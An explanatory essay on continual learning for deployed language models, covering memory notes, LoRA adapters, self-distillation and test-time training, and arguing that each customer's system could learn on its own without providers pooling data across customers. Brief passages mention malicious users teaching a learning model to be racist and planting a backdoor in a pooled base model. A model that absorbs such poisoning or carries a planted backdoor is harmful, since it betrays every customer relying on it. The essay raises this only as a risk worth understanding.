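# Giving every deployed AI the ability to learn, and pooling what they learn across customers

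## How deployed models are served, and what they keep from their work

Continual learning in artificial intelligence means lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. People routinely improve this way. An accountant is usually worth more to a firm in her second year than in her first, largely because of what she learned in the first. The large language models that businesses rent from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google learn this way only in part. According to Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter essay *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, such a system is often no better after months of use than on its first day.

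An upgrade that removed this limit could let every running copy of a model learn from its own work. Separately, it could merge what the copies learn into one model that all customers share. Businesses generally buy AI on terms that keep their data away from other businesses, which clearly obstructs merging, but it is much less clear that these terms stop each copy from learning. If they don't, then even without merging, the AI systems of many organisations could become far more capable at about the same time.

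### Weights, instances and the context window

A language model consists of an enormous set of numbers called weights. Each weight controls how strongly one unit in an artificial neural network influences another, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs text through the network, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this a huge number of times. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves acceptably. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's guide to the subject, explains that all this happens before release. Once the model is in use, the developer freezes the weights, so telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them.

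Freezing a model's weights helps avoid two problems. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, Transformer points out, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it lose its original training. Researchers call this second problem catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights hold old and new knowledge, so adjusting them to learn something new tends to overwrite what the model already knew. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it also affects large modern models.

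An accounting firm and a hospital in the United States might rent the same model from the provider, the company that trained it and runs it for them. The firm and the hospital are customers, each with its own contract. The firm uses the model to reconcile ledgers and draft tax returns, and the hospital uses it to write discharge letters and check insurance codes. Both start from the base model, the weights that the provider uses for every customer. The provider runs as many instances as the work requires, where an instance is one running copy of the model doing work for one customer. On a busy morning the firm might have two hundred instances and the hospital fifty. One group of chips can hold the weights once and process many requests at the same time, so a count of instances is really a count of streams of work. All the instances a provider runs, across all its customers, make up its fleet.

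If the weights are the same everywhere, an instance at the firm can differ from one at the hospital only because of what each is reading. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and its own earlier output. The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes each one from the frozen weights and whatever is in the window at that moment. Windows have become large. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old, could hold about two million tokens, which Transformer equates to some 25 novels.

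Within a single session, this allows something that looks a lot like learning. Suppose an instance at the accounting firm is going through a building contractor's accounts. Halfway down the ledger, a partner points out that the contractor's payments for hired scaffolding include a refundable deposit, which belongs on the balance sheet, not among the costs. The correction is now in the context window, so the instance treats the remaining entries properly. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) argues that "conditioning on the prompt" describes this better than "learning" does, because a change in the input changed the output while the model stayed the same.

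When the session ends, the context window is discarded. The weights did not change during the session, so they retain nothing about the scaffolding. The next instance that opens the contractor's ledger starts with the same weights and a new window, and it lists the deposit as a cost again. A hospital pharmacist who wants doses listed by time of day has to ask for this with every letter. Complaints about this are common, and some come from people who sell a remedy. In *AI needs to start learning on the job*, Zhang (2026), chief executive of the AI company Boltzbit, writes that models that solve old problems in structural biology still cannot remember a simple dislike from one day to the next.

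### Notes outside the weights, and changes to the weights

A lesson lasts beyond the session only if it is stored, either in notes outside the model or in the model's weights.

During or after a session, the model writes a short note ("scaffolding deposits for this client are refundable; book as an asset"). Ordinary software saves the note in a file or database that belongs to the customer. At the start of a later session, the software copies the relevant notes into the context window, or the model searches the store when it needs something, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The model, whose weights are frozen, then uses the note as it would have used the partner's spoken correction. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

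Notes appeal to businesses because anyone can read, correct or delete them. But they take up room in the window, and the customer pays for the model to reread them in every session. Having the information also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it well. The software company C3 AI has a proprietary programming system that does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that models which could look up the documentation passed only 11 percent of C3's internal coding tests. Adding agents and tools brought frontier models to about 60 percent, at roughly two minutes a response. C3 is a hard case, since few workplaces run on a programming system that the model has never seen, but its results are a reason not to assume that notes work as well as training.

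Storing the lesson in the weights requires training the model further on a record of the work. For the firm, that record might be several thousand ledgers with the partners' corrections. What the model learns this way takes up no space in the context window and does not have to be looked up. It can include judgement that an experienced employee shows across many examples but never manages to write down. However, nobody can delete a single mistaken lesson from the weights, and further training again risks making the model forget what it learned before.

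Engineers can limit that danger with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train separately and add to a base model without changing the model's own weights. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), saves space by storing the adjustments to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full set of adjustments would take nearly 17 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 takes 65,536. A whole adapter needs about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. A provider could therefore keep a single copy of the base model, with one adapter for the accounting firm and another for the hospital, and apply the right adapter to each request.

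An adapter's small size also limits how much it can change a model. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter can still weaken the model's old abilities even though the base weights stay the same, because it alters what the combined model produces. When the publisher and information company Thomson Reuters tried simple LoRA tuning, Lorica writes, its models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things.

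### Memory products in December 2026

Notes have become a standard feature. OpenAI brought memory to ChatGPT in April 2024, at first as a list of facts that the system saved mainly when a user asked it to. A year later the company added a background process that goes through past chats and decides what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version that followed in June 2026, which also revises its notes as time passes. For example, it updates a note about a trip to Singapore planned for July to say that the trip took place in July. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, followed a similar path. *The End of Starting Over* (Microsoft, 2026) dates Copilot's first saved memories to July 2025 and its use of past chats to March 2026, and announces that memory is now spreading to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Administrators can switch it off for a whole organisation.

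Anthropic's Claude saves short files, one per topic, during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, where correcting one file makes the name right in every later conversation. Individual subscribers get memory by default. On the business plans it is off until the customer's administrator turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

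Those products mostly serve one person at a time. The memory that Anthropic sells for agents, meaning instances that carry out long tasks with little supervision, is more relevant to learning on the job. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how a customer can let several agents share one store of files. The customer can make parts of the store read-only, use a log to trace each entry to the session it came from, and roll back mistakes. The Japanese company Rakuten, an early user, cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97 percent. That is a striking reduction for a method that doesn't change the model's weights, but these agents were avoiding mistakes that earlier sessions had already made, and notes should help most with such mistakes.

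Stores like these get cluttered. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a further feature, in research preview, in which a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The old store stays intact, so the customer can compare the two and discard the new one.

With such tools, the accounting firm could already solve its scaffolding problem. One instance writes the note, and every instance the firm connects to the store can read it the next day. But Anthropic does not offer Claude's memory to organisations that have agreements with it under HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and it also excludes its managed agents from HIPAA use. A hospital with such an agreement would have to build its own store of notes and feed them into each session itself.

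None of these products carries the firm's notes to the hospital. Data isolation is the set of contractual and technical rules that keep one customer's data from reaching other customers or the provider's training runs. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says that OpenAI does not train its models on a business customer's conversations or memories by default, and that each memory is tied to a single account, so even colleagues in the same workspace cannot share one. These terms are typical, though contracts differ in their wording, sometimes in ways that matter.

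Providers also change a model's weights for a single customer, mostly as a one-off job. The customer gathers examples, the provider's software trains the model on them, and the tuned model then stays frozen until somebody pays for another round. Google lets customers tune its Gemini models this way, using LoRA. OpenAI is closing a similar service, and under its retirement schedule, self-serve training jobs end on 6 January 2027. According to the company's notice, reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

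Microsoft has gone furthest towards continual learning. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a closed environment, inside the customer's security boundary, where a model practises the customer's workflows and training reinforces what succeeds. The tuned models stay inside that boundary, and only staff with access to the underlying data may use them. In Microsoft's human-resources department, the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13 to 87 percent. The accounting firm EY is tuning an agent in such an environment and plans to give it to 75,000 tax professionals.

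Microsoft says the system improves with each interaction, but the weights may not change each time. The same loop also produces search indexes, written instructions and the software around the model, and any of these could explain a day-to-day gain. Access is also limited, as Frontier Tuning was still in private preview when Microsoft (2026) admitted more customers on 18 November.

No large provider has yet announced a generally available service in which each customer's weights keep changing during use. Gradient Flow attributes the delay as much to trust as to tools, since a business that lets a model alter itself needs to know how to audit and undo the changes. Some people at the laboratories expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, and Transformer reported at the start of the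 year that other researchers agreed.

Suppose a provider gives every deployed instance the ability to keep learning from its work. A firm's ledgers stay with the firm and a hospital's records stay with the hospital, as their contracts require. What does keeping the data separate prevent?

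## The ability to learn and the things learned

The provider can keep the firm's ledgers away from the hospital and still send both of them the same software update. To see what withholding the ledgers does prevent, we need to distinguish how a system learns from what it has learned, which is easier with a little notation.

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents get better over a series of related work assignments, use one equation for every kind of lasting improvement. They write θ (theta) for the model's weights, s for the state that the system keeps outside the weights, and e for the experience it can learn from, such as records of its work, error messages, corrections and grades. A learning rule, U, turns these into new weights and a new state:

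(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The prime marks a value after the update. The state s includes memories and skills. A skill is a written procedure or small program that an agent loads when a task needs it. Zhao and colleagues also count prompts, tools and the control code around the model as part of s.

When the partner at the accounting firm explains the scaffolding deposit, the explanation is part of e. If the system saves a note, only s changes, so the rule gives (θ, s′). Further training on several thousand corrected ledgers would change θ as well. For a frozen model without memory, the rule returns the original θ and s, whatever e contains.

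The weights also take part in the learning, which is why θ appears inside the brackets. When a model selects which lessons to write down, its weights carry out part of U. A provider can therefore improve the ability of a customer's AI to learn by rewriting the software that saves notes and starts training runs, or by supplying a base model that is better at selecting what to keep. According to Zhao and colleagues, fixed workflows still handle much of the learning process in current products such as OpenAI's Codex, and the agent makes some of the choices within them.

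### Replacing the rule and mixing the experience

Now give the firm the number 1 and the hospital the number 2. If each learns only from its own work, there are two separate equations:

(θ₁′, s₁′) = U(θ₁, s₁, e₁)

(θ₂′, s₂′) = U(θ₂, s₂, e₂)

Shipping the ability to learn means replacing U for every customer, and nothing else in the equations has to change on the day of the update. The firm has the same weights and notes as before, and its system improves only as new experience comes in. Six months later the two systems might differ a good deal, even though the provider gave both the same rule, because one has learned about builders' deposits and the other about discharge letters. The rules can also diverge. If an instance at the firm worked out a better way of choosing which corrections to record and stored it in s₁, the firm would then be learning by a slightly different U.

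Pooling means that one customer's weights or state depend on another customer's experience. Somehow e₂ has got into the firm's equation:

(θ₁′, s₁′) = U(θ₁, s₁, e₁, e₂)

The provider has pooled if a different year at the hospital, with other patients and other mistakes but everything else the same, would have changed the firm's weights or notes. This test applies whether the provider trains on the hospital's records, averages the hospital's adapter into the firm's, or copies a note across. Pooling would usually produce one model or one memory that all customers use, but the test also covers a provider that gives each customer its own blend.

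A provider can do either of these things without the other, which gives four combinations, and people have built or described all of them.

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with neither the ability to learn nor a way to share what one agent works out. Users of the AI agent OpenClaw typically install skills from a central hub, and those skills then don't change. If one user's agent finds a better procedure, the next user's agent has to find it again.

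*SkillOS* (2026) presents a method for training a model to manage a growing collection of skills. It is an example of learning without sharing, because it treats memory as "a single agent's private artifact" and leaves shared memory to future research.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the clearest example of pooling with no local learning. One of its authors summarised this part in a comment on an essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). The developer in the scenario adds another round of training every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. A copy at the accounting firm would improve when the new weights arrived, even if it had done nothing itself.

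*FederatedSkill* (2026) combines the two. Agents send a server proposed changes to their skills, and the server merges them much as programmers merge edits to the same code. The server also uses a profile of each user's agent to tailor the updates it returns, because a single shared library tends to suit few users well.

| | No pooling | Pooling |
|---|---|---|
| **No local learning** | Neither: fixed skills from a hub, as Ma and colleagues describe | Pooling only: the weekly, then daily retraining in *AI 2027* |
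| **Local learning** | Learning alone: one agent's private skills in *SkillOS* | Both: merged and individually adjusted skills in *FederatedSkill* |

A provider that moves all its customers from the upper left cell to the lower left has upgraded everybody and merged nothing.

### Cases that strain the definitions

AIs can pool what they learn through a shared skill library as well as through weights. Ma and colleagues built SkillClaw to fix the forgetfulness they describe. Each user's agent uploads full records of its sessions, including failed tool calls. At night, another language-model agent sorts the records by skill, compares successes with failures, and rewrites skills or adds new ones. The system tests each rewritten skill against the current version on users' idle machines, keeps the better one, and sends the result to all users for the next day. In the experiment, eight simulated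 users worked this way for six days with Qwen3-Max.

This process changes no weights, but it is pooling because the instructions that the first user's agent follows on Tuesday depend on what happened to the other seven users on Monday. Having the same library is not enough to count as pooling. If the provider's staff had written all the skills from public software manuals, every customer would have the same s, but it would not depend on any customer's experience.

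A harder case is an engineer who reads complaints. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists object that the model abbreviates drug names. An engineer at the provider adds a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every session, telling the model to write the names out in full. The new prompt goes to all customers. Prompts are part of s, so the accounting firm's state now depends on the hospital's experience, which means the provider has pooled. This is true even though a person did the learning, because U can include people as well as programs.

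It is better to treat pooling as a matter of degree than to reject the definition over this case. The sentence about drug names carries almost no information from the hospital, while a nightly rewrite based on every session can carry a great deal. Software companies have always fixed a fault for everyone after one customer reported it, and nobody thinks of this as merging what the customers know. But it would be odd to exclude such fixes because a human made them, since an agent could read the same complaints and write the same sentence. If the hospital's own IT staff had put the sentence into the hospital's own prompt, the hospital would have learned alone.

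The engineer might also respond to complaints by changing U, for example to stop the memory from filling up with trivia. That raises the question of whether a provider can develop a good learning rule without customers' data.

A company with 100,000 employees may have a single contract with the provider. If all its instances write to one store of notes, or train one set of weights, a lesson from the Leeds office can reach the Osaka office overnight. This would feel like pooling to the employees, but under the definitions it is learning alone, because nothing has passed from one customer to another. Two neighbouring dentists with separate contracts are pooling if their systems swap notes. The definitions depend on the contract because data isolation usually does. A customer that learns alone may therefore have a lot of experience to learn from, or very little.

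*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a hosted service where several teams store their skills and an improvement to a shared skill reaches every agent and product that relies on it. This pools learning across customers if the teams have different employers, but not if they all work for the same one.

Size also affects what a customer can afford. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) points out that a set of weights is cheap to run only when it serves many streams of work at once, and roughly estimates that DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400. If an adapter isn't enough and learning requires changing all of a model's weights, a big company can keep its own version busy, but a single user might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work.

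The accounting firm is one customer of the provider but has many clients of its own, so a lesson from the building contractor's ledger could help another client who is the contractor's closest rival. This is still learning alone in the sense used here, and the firm is responsible for keeping the two clients' affairs apart.

### Sharing content, from 2008 to 2026

The distinction is older than language models. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an argument, conducted mostly by blog post in late 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Much of the dispute depended on the difference between content and architecture, which Hanson defined towards the end. A system's content is its "small modular features", and its architecture is its most important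 and least modular ones. Content corresponds roughly to what builds up in θ and s, while architecture includes U and the rest of the basic design.

Hanson expected AI systems to improve mainly by accumulating content. If developers kept to common standards and could use each other's content, the whole AI sector might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could easily share what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further knowledge on it. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language", even if both run exactly the same source code. Yudkowsky thought it would usually be easier to give each system some standard examples and let it redo the learning, especially as computing became cheaper. (If the examples came from other customers' work, that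 would still be pooling.) Yudkowsky also expected that code improvements wouldn't spread, because a change that helps one system is hard to transplant into another written differently.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies tend to appear in many incompatible styles and later settle on one that comes to look obvious. Hanson argued that commercial developers try much harder than academics to match standards, so groups that shared their improvements would generally beat loners who started from scratch. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't just raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that a baby also inherits a sense of which patterns to look for, that adults then tell it a great deal, and that an AI would similarly have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

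Language models acquire those chunks from the text they train on, so each customer's system has a very large stock of shared content before it learns anything on the job.

About fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review on the forum LessWrong, treated the sharing of content and of algorithms as separate predictions and judged Hanson right on both. The verdict on algorithms is easy to accept, because an improvement to the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, can help every product that uses it. The verdict on content met more resistance. The review pointed out that averaging the weights of two separately tuned image generators can give a sensible mixture, but one commenter answered that exchanging knowledge between language models still seemed "approximately impossible". Another cited research in which averaging worked for language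 models too, but agreed that the need for a common starting point was an obstacle, since most language models don't share one.

Within one provider's fleet, the customers' systems all start from the same base model. This brings them close to an exception Yudkowsky allowed for in 2008, that of similar agents whose designers had equipped them to trade content with each other. The apple problem might still grow as the copies learn separately. But every customer runs the same code, which removes the obstacle to trading code and makes a new learning rule unusually easy to distribute across the fleet.

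Patel's 2025 essay treated the two steps as one. AIs would learn on the job all over the economy, and because they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Five months later, Patel separated the steps in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Ilya Sutskever of the AI company SSI. Sutskever compared a future system to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who is eager but doesn't know much yet, and who goes off to learn programming or medicine. Patel suggested that such a learning algorithm would enter the world the way a new worker joins an organisation, and Sutskever agreed.

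Patel then argued that if instances learned every skill at the same time, and somebody combined what they had learned, the resulting model could do every job. It would function as a superintelligence even if it never improved its own software, and humans cannot merge their minds this way. Asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment, Sutskever said that rapid economic growth was likely, though its speed was hard to predict, and talked about having many AIs that learn quickly. He did not address merging, and his prediction did not depend on it, because many quick learners could drive growth without sharing what they learned, whereas Patel's single model requires somebody to combine the lessons.

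In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel admits to "glossing over" the difference between updating one user's weights and pooling all the separate versions back into the main model. Patel writes that pooling may be technically harder, but that people will solve that too in due time.

Besides the technical difficulty, the gloss hides that only some of the essay's predictions depend on pooling. Patel expects customers to find it hard to change providers, since they would lose a worker with months of experience of their organisation. Learning alone is enough for that, and for the prediction that AI minds will become more varied, which pooling would tend to work against. But Patel also predicts that the leading provider will pull further ahead, as more use makes its model smarter and a smarter model attracts more use. This requires customers' experience to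 reach the shared model. So does the worry that a malicious user could plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the user can exploit later, in the model that everybody starts from.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose that pooling never comes, because customers' contracts forbid it and providers keep to the contracts. There is still an argument that many customers' systems could become much more capable together:

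1. A provider can deliver the ability to learn in an update that contains no customer data.
2. Data isolation bars the movement of learned content between customers. It does not bar learning within one customer.
3. One customer's experience is enough for large gains in capability.
4. The gains come to many customers at about the same time.

Therefore a simultaneous jump, a large rise in capability at many customers within the same short period, is possible with data isolation intact.

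The accounting firm and the hospital would then both receive the new U in the same week. The firm's system would learn from ledgers and the hospital's from discharge letters. Neither system would ever benefit from the other's work, yet both would be far better at their jobs by the following year. If a single customer's experience taught a system little, the two would still improve together, but only slightly. If the hospital's system took five years to improve as much as the firm's did in five months, both might improve a great deal without a shared jump.

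## Whether the ability to learn can be delivered without customer data

The first premise, that the update need not contain customer data, is already true when an AI learns by keeping notes. The provider ships every customer the same memory software with an empty store. Learning that changes the model's weights is harder to deliver, and the candidate methods differ in what the provider would ship and how a customer could undo what was learned.

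| Way of learning | What the provider ships | What changes at the customer | Where the change is stored | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better note-taking | Memory software, and a base model trained to write and use notes | The notes, while the weights stay frozen | The customer's file store | Edit or delete the note |
| Adapter trained on sessions | A training procedure and the software to run it | A small set of extra weights | One adapter per customer or team | Detach the adapter, or restore an earlier copy |
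| Weights that update during use | A base model of a new design, with its update procedure built in | Some of the model's own weights, as it reads | A private copy of those weights | Reload the earlier weights |
| Rehearsal in simulated tasks | Software that lets the model write practice tasks and train on them | An adapter or other weights, plus the practice tasks | With the customer's other weights and files | Restore the earlier weights and delete the tasks |

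Nothing in the second column has to contain customer data, such as a ledger or a discharge letter, but it is less clear whether the provider would need such data to build what the column lists.

A provider can train a base model to take better notes before release. One instance finishes a practice task and writes notes, and a fresh instance attempts related tasks with those notes in its context window. Training reinforces the notes that raise the fresh instance's score, with a small penalty for length. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* gives a reason to expect limits to what notes can teach. It argues that if a series of students who had never touched a saxophone each read the notes of everyone before them and then had a first try, no notes would let the last student play well. The rule about scaffolding deposits is much easier to write down than saxophone technique, but an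 experienced accountant's judgement may not be.

### Training a model to match its better-informed self

To put a lesson into an adapter, the software needs a training target. The record of a session is a poor one, partly because it includes the model's mistakes. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, another of Patel's essays, also points out that people don't get better at a job by recalling a transcript of each day. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so it needs a way to score behaviour. Automatic tests can score computer code, but not most discharge letters.

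On-policy self-distillation gets round both problems by using one model in two roles. The student is the model without the session's context, and the teacher is the same model with it. After the partner at the accounting firm explains the scaffolding deposit, the procedure runs like this:

1. The software stores the task, x (booking the contractor's ledger), and the context, c (the partner's correction).
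2. The student sees only x and writes an answer, y. Researchers call the method "on-policy" because the training text comes from the model under training.
3. The teacher sees both x and c. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and computes, at each position, how probable it finds every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights, or only its adapter, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

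If this works, the student later books such deposits correctly with no correction in its window. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

L(θ) = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here pₜ is the student's set of probabilities for the token at position t, given x and the answer so far. qₜ is the teacher's set, which is also given c. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over every possible token, and it is zero when the two sets are the same.

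Suppose the student has written "Book the deposit under" and only two words could follow. The student gives "costs" a probability of 0.8 and "assets" 0.2. The teacher, with the partner's correction in view, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then

KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

If a training step moves the student's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.51. The correction makes little difference to the words "Book the deposit", so the student and teacher nearly agree on them. Those tokens add almost nothing to the loss, so training mostly affects the prediction of the word that was wrong.

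Two groups published versions of this method in January 2026. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives an expert's worked example. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), it receives feedback, such as an error message. In one example from the second paper, a small open model writes a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher then differs from the student mainly where the code sets the end of the range. Two months later, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to whatever a user says next. When a user who wanted only YES or NO complains about a longer answer, the training penalises the extra words.

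The teacher's probabilities replace a score, so nobody has to grade the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), where π is the probability that the model gives to answer y, x is the request and c is the added context. The reward is high when the context makes the answer more likely. This helps only if the context improves the model, which they checked on a benchmark of requests to software tools. The model chose the right call 42 percent of the time unaided and every time with a worked example in view. The example showed a correct response to the same request, so the model could have achieved the perfect score by copying. But the researchers also read 50 of the model's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid, which suggests that it was doing more than that.

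Because there is no outside score, nothing checks whether the context is correct. If the partner is wrong about the deposit, the student learns the mistake as readily as it would learn a correct fact.

The method also needs a model that is good at using what is in its context window. In Shenfeld's tests, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Commercial models are generally much larger, so they ought to make better teachers. A model's skill at using its context comes from its general training rather than from the customer, which is important for the first premise.

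### How much the model forgets

A customer's system would have to learn for years without losing what it already knew. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined soon after training moved to the next. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Its programming score rose from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while its average on the other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, gained less on programming and lost slightly more elsewhere.

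Training on longer sequences of subjects has gone less well. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with Hübotter's version on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another. It learned quickly at first, reaching 56 percent in mathematics against 45 for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34 percent, barely above the untrained model's, and its tool use score was 10 percent, compared with 49 for the untrained model. The model trained with GRPO finished above the untrained model in every subject. When the teacher's weights followed the student's quickly, the model collapsed after the third subject. Wang and colleagues trace this to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's quirks at every token, and the updated teacher then passes them back more strongly.

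The two sets of findings are compatible. In Shenfeld's sequence, the model learned from expert examples, and the main rival method was ordinary fine-tuning, which causes a lot of forgetting. GRPO changes a model more conservatively and is harder to outperform. Wang's result is more worrying for a system that learns on the job, because a workplace keeps producing slightly different tasks. In tests after training on a single subject, the damage was worst on tasks moderately similar to the new material, as ledgers and tax returns could easily be. These tasks were similar enough for the training to interfere with them but too different to benefit from it.

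Wang and colleagues found a partial remedy in freezing the teacher and refreshing it only occasionally, which gave steadier results in mathematics. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) has a larger model rewrite the training examples in a style closer to the smaller model's own, and reports almost no forgetting on 14 benchmarks after medical training. None of these experiments used a provider's confidential customer records. Forgetting may limit how much a customer's system can learn, but it doesn't make the update depend on anyone else's data.

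### Weights that change as the model reads

An adapter usually learns after the session. In *test-time training*, some of the weights change during it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that tries to predict each token of the text in front of it, measures its error, and takes a small training step after every thousand tokens or so:

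new W = old W − η × (average gradient of the error)

W is the set of weights that can change, η sets the step size, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest. Only one type of layer changes, and only in the last quarter of the network, where each changing layer is paired with a frozen one that protects what the model learned before release.

An ordinary model gains little from such steps, so Tandon and colleagues first prepare theirs with *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn. Before release, the model takes its small steps on a passage of text while a program measures how well it predicts along the way. The program then adjusts the starting weights so that the steps will help more on the next passage. The passages are the same kind of general text used to train other language models, so the provider can prepare the model this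 way without seeing any customer's work.

With 3 billion weights, the resulting model used passages of up to 128,000 tokens as well as a standard transformer did, and at that length it ran 2.7 times faster. But learning a job is different from reading one long document. The method starts each document from the original weights, so a provider would have to save the altered weights for each customer, and the experiments don't show how well those weights would work after months of updates. The amount of computation is also a problem. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) looks for a procedure that needs less, because running the full calculation through every changing layer would take a lot.

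In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a more general design. They point out that a standard transformer has parts that respond to every new token and parts that never change after training, with nothing in between. Their model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at intermediate speeds. The faster blocks adapt immediately but soon forget, while the slower ones retain lasting information. Hope also learns its own update procedure. In the previous section's notation, much of U is now inside θ, so a provider that ships new weights also ships a new learning rule.

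### Rehearsal in simulated tasks

One customer's sessions may contain very few examples of the things most worth learning. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel suggests that a model could make up for this by practising in a simulation it builds from what it has seen at work. He calls this dreaming. At the accounting firm, the model might invent a hundred contractors with refundable deposits and disputed invoices, and try different ways of booking those deposits and invoices.

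Dreaming has a precedent in games. EfficientZero, an AI system that plays dozens of imagined games for every step of a real one, would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to practise. Patel calls dreaming "much more speculative" than self-distillation, since a workplace is far harder to simulate than a game.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a limited version, in which a model has periods when it takes in nothing new. First it uses a form of self-distillation to move recent learning from its fast-changing weights into a small set of newly added ones. Then it writes its own practice texts. A separate copy of the model trains on each selected text, and the text earns a reward if that copy does better on a test. This second step needs a score, which self-distillation had made unnecessary. The model can invent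 ledgers, but something has to test whether practising on them helps with real ones. The firm could use its own past ledgers for that, so the provider would still need to ship only the learning machinery.

### Whether the rule itself needs customers' work

A learning rule that does well on public benchmarks might still do badly at the hospital, where it has to distinguish lasting lessons from passing remarks and detect when an old lesson is out of date. The obvious way to improve the rule is to watch many systems learn in real workplaces for months, see where they go wrong, and change it. Data isolation keeps most records of that learning from the provider. If a good rule can't be made without those records, pooling would have to come before each system learns on its own, and the first premise would be false.

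Experience with products gives this objection some weight. Patel writes that the systems that successfully learn from live use have each learned the same thing for all users, from the data of millions of them. The code editor Cursor, for example, has a model that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. Patel had not seen a model learn different things for different users, and one session yields too little data for today's training methods. Engram, a start-up, is trying to make models learn different things for different customers by training a separate adapter for each team. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders say they want to deploy quickly so they can learn from real-world feedback.

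Yet the main ingredients didn't come from confidential work. Tandon and colleagues' model learned from general text how to learn, and self-distillation relies on an ability that language models already have. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The models got somewhat better at following instructions and lost little of their other abilities. The same method also adapted a model to individual users' tastes, although those users were simulated.

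The easiest way for a provider to get closer to real work is to have its own staff use the model. According to *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Anthropic's employees used the company's Mythos model from February, four months before the public could. An AI company has its own ledgers, contracts and job applicants, so it could test much of what the accounting firm would need, though it has no patients.

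Some customers would also agree to share their work. Patel expects providers to subsidise customers that allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those that refuse. Hospitals would probably be among the most reluctant to agree.

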